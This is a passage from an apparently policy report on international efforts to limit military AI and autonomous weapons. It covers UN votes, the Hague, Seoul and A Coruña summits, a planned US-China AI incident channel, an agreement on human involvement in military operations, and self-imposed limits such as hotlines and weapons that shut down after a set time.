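Campaigners blame the consensus rule. Verity Coyle, a director at Human Rights Watch, said some states had been "weaponizing" it to prevent progress. Supporters of a ban could negotiate elsewhere, as opponents of anti-personnel mines did in 1997 when they agreed a treaty without the United States, Russia or China. That would produce stricter rules sooner, but they would not bind the governments whose mutual fear drives the competition. Even the most reluctant military power might accept rules made by consensus,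 because it could have vetoed them.

### Votes and declarations

Support for a treaty is broad outside Geneva. In October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution that the Red Cross described as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. Such resolutions are not binding, and which states are missing matters more than how many joined the call.

Votes in the UN General Assembly in 2025 suggest that the largest powers were willing to concede little. The Assembly voted by 167 to 5 to hold informal exchanges on military AI, with the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. A second resolution, which demanded that humans keep control of the systems that command nuclear weapons, passed by 118 to 9. The United States, Russia,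 Britain and France were among those against. But the American, British and French governments had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of every action critical to using nuclear weapons. They may have objected to the Assembly's authority or the resolution's wording more than to the principle, so a vote against a resolution is imperfect evidence of what a government would do.

Governments have also held three summits on the responsible use of military AI. The first, at The Hague in 2023, ended with a modest call to action that both the United States and China endorsed. The second, in Seoul in 2024, produced a "blueprint" endorsed by about 60 countries, including the United States but not China. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration on human responsibility, testing and training. The United States and China did not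 endorse it, although it was not binding.

Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said at A Coruña that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did. This is closer to an assurance game as this report defines the terms, so good information about whether adversaries are limiting themselves could address his concern.

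### The American and Chinese channel

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI under Trump in September 2026, at a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After a summit later that month, they said they would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

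On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, described plans to share methods of testing advanced models and to set up direct alerts, but VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the channel was working. A week later nobody had announced who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gave 27 November as the agreed date for the next round. It is unclear whether that meeting took place.

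A working channel could help a government avoid mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack. In the earlier example of an unexplained attack, a government thought it 68 per cent likely that the attack was deliberate. If a peaceful rival would send a prompt warning after nine accidents in ten, and a hostile rival would send a false one after three attacks in ten, receiving a warning would lower that estimate to 41 per cent. Records that were hard to fake would lower it further.

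Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report such incidents, he said, and then agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, are leading the talks, and both also handle trade. If a naval drone opened fire by mistake, admirals would know first, so the separate work on military communications may matter more.

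Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", Lawder and Chiacu report. None of the written statements released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that AI should always remain under human control, but mentions no military limit. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

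The effect of the understanding depends largely on what "involved" means. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, asks whether a commander could approve an operation as a whole or would have to confirm each strike. Under the looser reading, an officer who launched 500 autonomous drones with one order would comply. A person always activates an autonomous weapon, so the understanding would then restrict neither army. It could still be a useful first step because it gives officials on both sides specific wording to debate.

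### Why leaders and laggards distrust each other's proposals

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said afterwards that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former American national-security official, argues that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks.

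A country that is behind gains time from a pause, so the country ahead has reason to suspect its motives for proposing one. Tsar Nicholas II called the Hague peace conference of 1899 partly because Russia could not easily afford to match Austria-Hungary's new artillery. A country that is behind can also distrust a proposal from the country ahead. In 1946 the United States, which alone had atomic bombs, offered to give them up once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere. Soviet leaders saw the offer as a plan to keep their country permanently behind and refused it.

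An agreement can still be useful when the country that is behind wants it in order to slow the leader. That country also wants the agreement to last, so it has a reason to comply until it catches up. A leader whose advantage is shrinking anyway may get better terms now than later. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty when the Soviets had roughly caught up in long-range missiles and neither side could expect a deal to keep it behind. If American and Chinese AI are close, unequal positions may be less of an obstacle than they were in 1946, although neither government is likely to admit that the two are about level.

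### Limits a state can adopt alone

A state that limits itself still faces its rival's weapons, so it may feel as much pressure as before. The concern is that this pressure leads to harmful programmes, and a self-imposed limit can make a programme less harmful even if the pressure remains. Whether the limit lasts depends mainly on how much it weakens the state in battle.

| Limit | Military cost | Trust needed |
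|---|---|---|
| A human decides on any use of nuclear weapons | Very little, if some forces would survive a first strike | Hardly any |
| A hotline, and staff to answer it | None | None |
| Weapons that shut down after a set time or outside a set area | Usually small | Little |
| Thorough testing before fielding | Delay, which matters most when war is near | Little in peacetime |
| A human approves every strike | Small with a good link, large under jamming | A great deal, in some wars |

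A country with missile submarines at sea doesn't have to retaliate within seconds, so it risks little by waiting for a president to decide. Waiting is riskier for a country that expects to lose its leaders and most of its missiles in the first strike, and that fear led the Soviet Union to build its "dead hand". Protecting nuclear forces therefore makes it easier to keep humans in charge of them. A limit that keeps humans in charge still doesn't cover the software a president relies on to know whether missiles are coming.

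Hotlines cost almost nothing, but they only work if both sides answer. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after messages in the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart. The United States and the Soviet Union had more success with a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, which set rules for how ships and aircraft should behave near each other and had naval officers meet every year to review complaints. In 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems, which would limit how armies use them near each other but not how many they own.

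Weapons that shut themselves down have a long history. The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines required drifting mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them, and torpedoes to become harmless if they missed. The Stuxnet computer worm had a date after which it would stop spreading. The rule for mines would also suit a drone that has lost contact with its operator. An enemy who knew a weapon's time limit could try to wait it out, so an army might publish the rule but keep the exact limit secret.

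One state can also stop an automatic spiral by itself. In the earlier example, both sides' software answered every ten patrols with twelve. If one side instead sets its software to answer ten with eight and leaves any larger response to an officer, each full exchange multiplies the number of patrols by 1.2 × 0.8, or 0.96, so the numbers slowly fall. The cautious side is outnumbered by about a fifth for a while, which may matter near a disputed island but rarely decides anything before a person can step in.

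Officials could adopt most of these limits now without relying on anything their rivals say. Some have not done so, and the Pentagon can now waive many of its own tests, which suggests that fear of a rival is only one of the obstacles.

Governments find a limit harder to keep when it could seriously weaken their defences. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had all given up anti-personnel mines under the 1997 treaty. In 2025, with Russia's army fighting in Ukraine, all five decided to leave. They border Russia, which had never joined, and their governments said they needed every available means of defence. They knew what mines do to civilians and had done without them for over a decade. More than 150 other countries have stayed in the treaty, but few of them expect a Russian invasion. A ban on autonomous weapons that Russia refused to join would put the same five governments in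 the same position.
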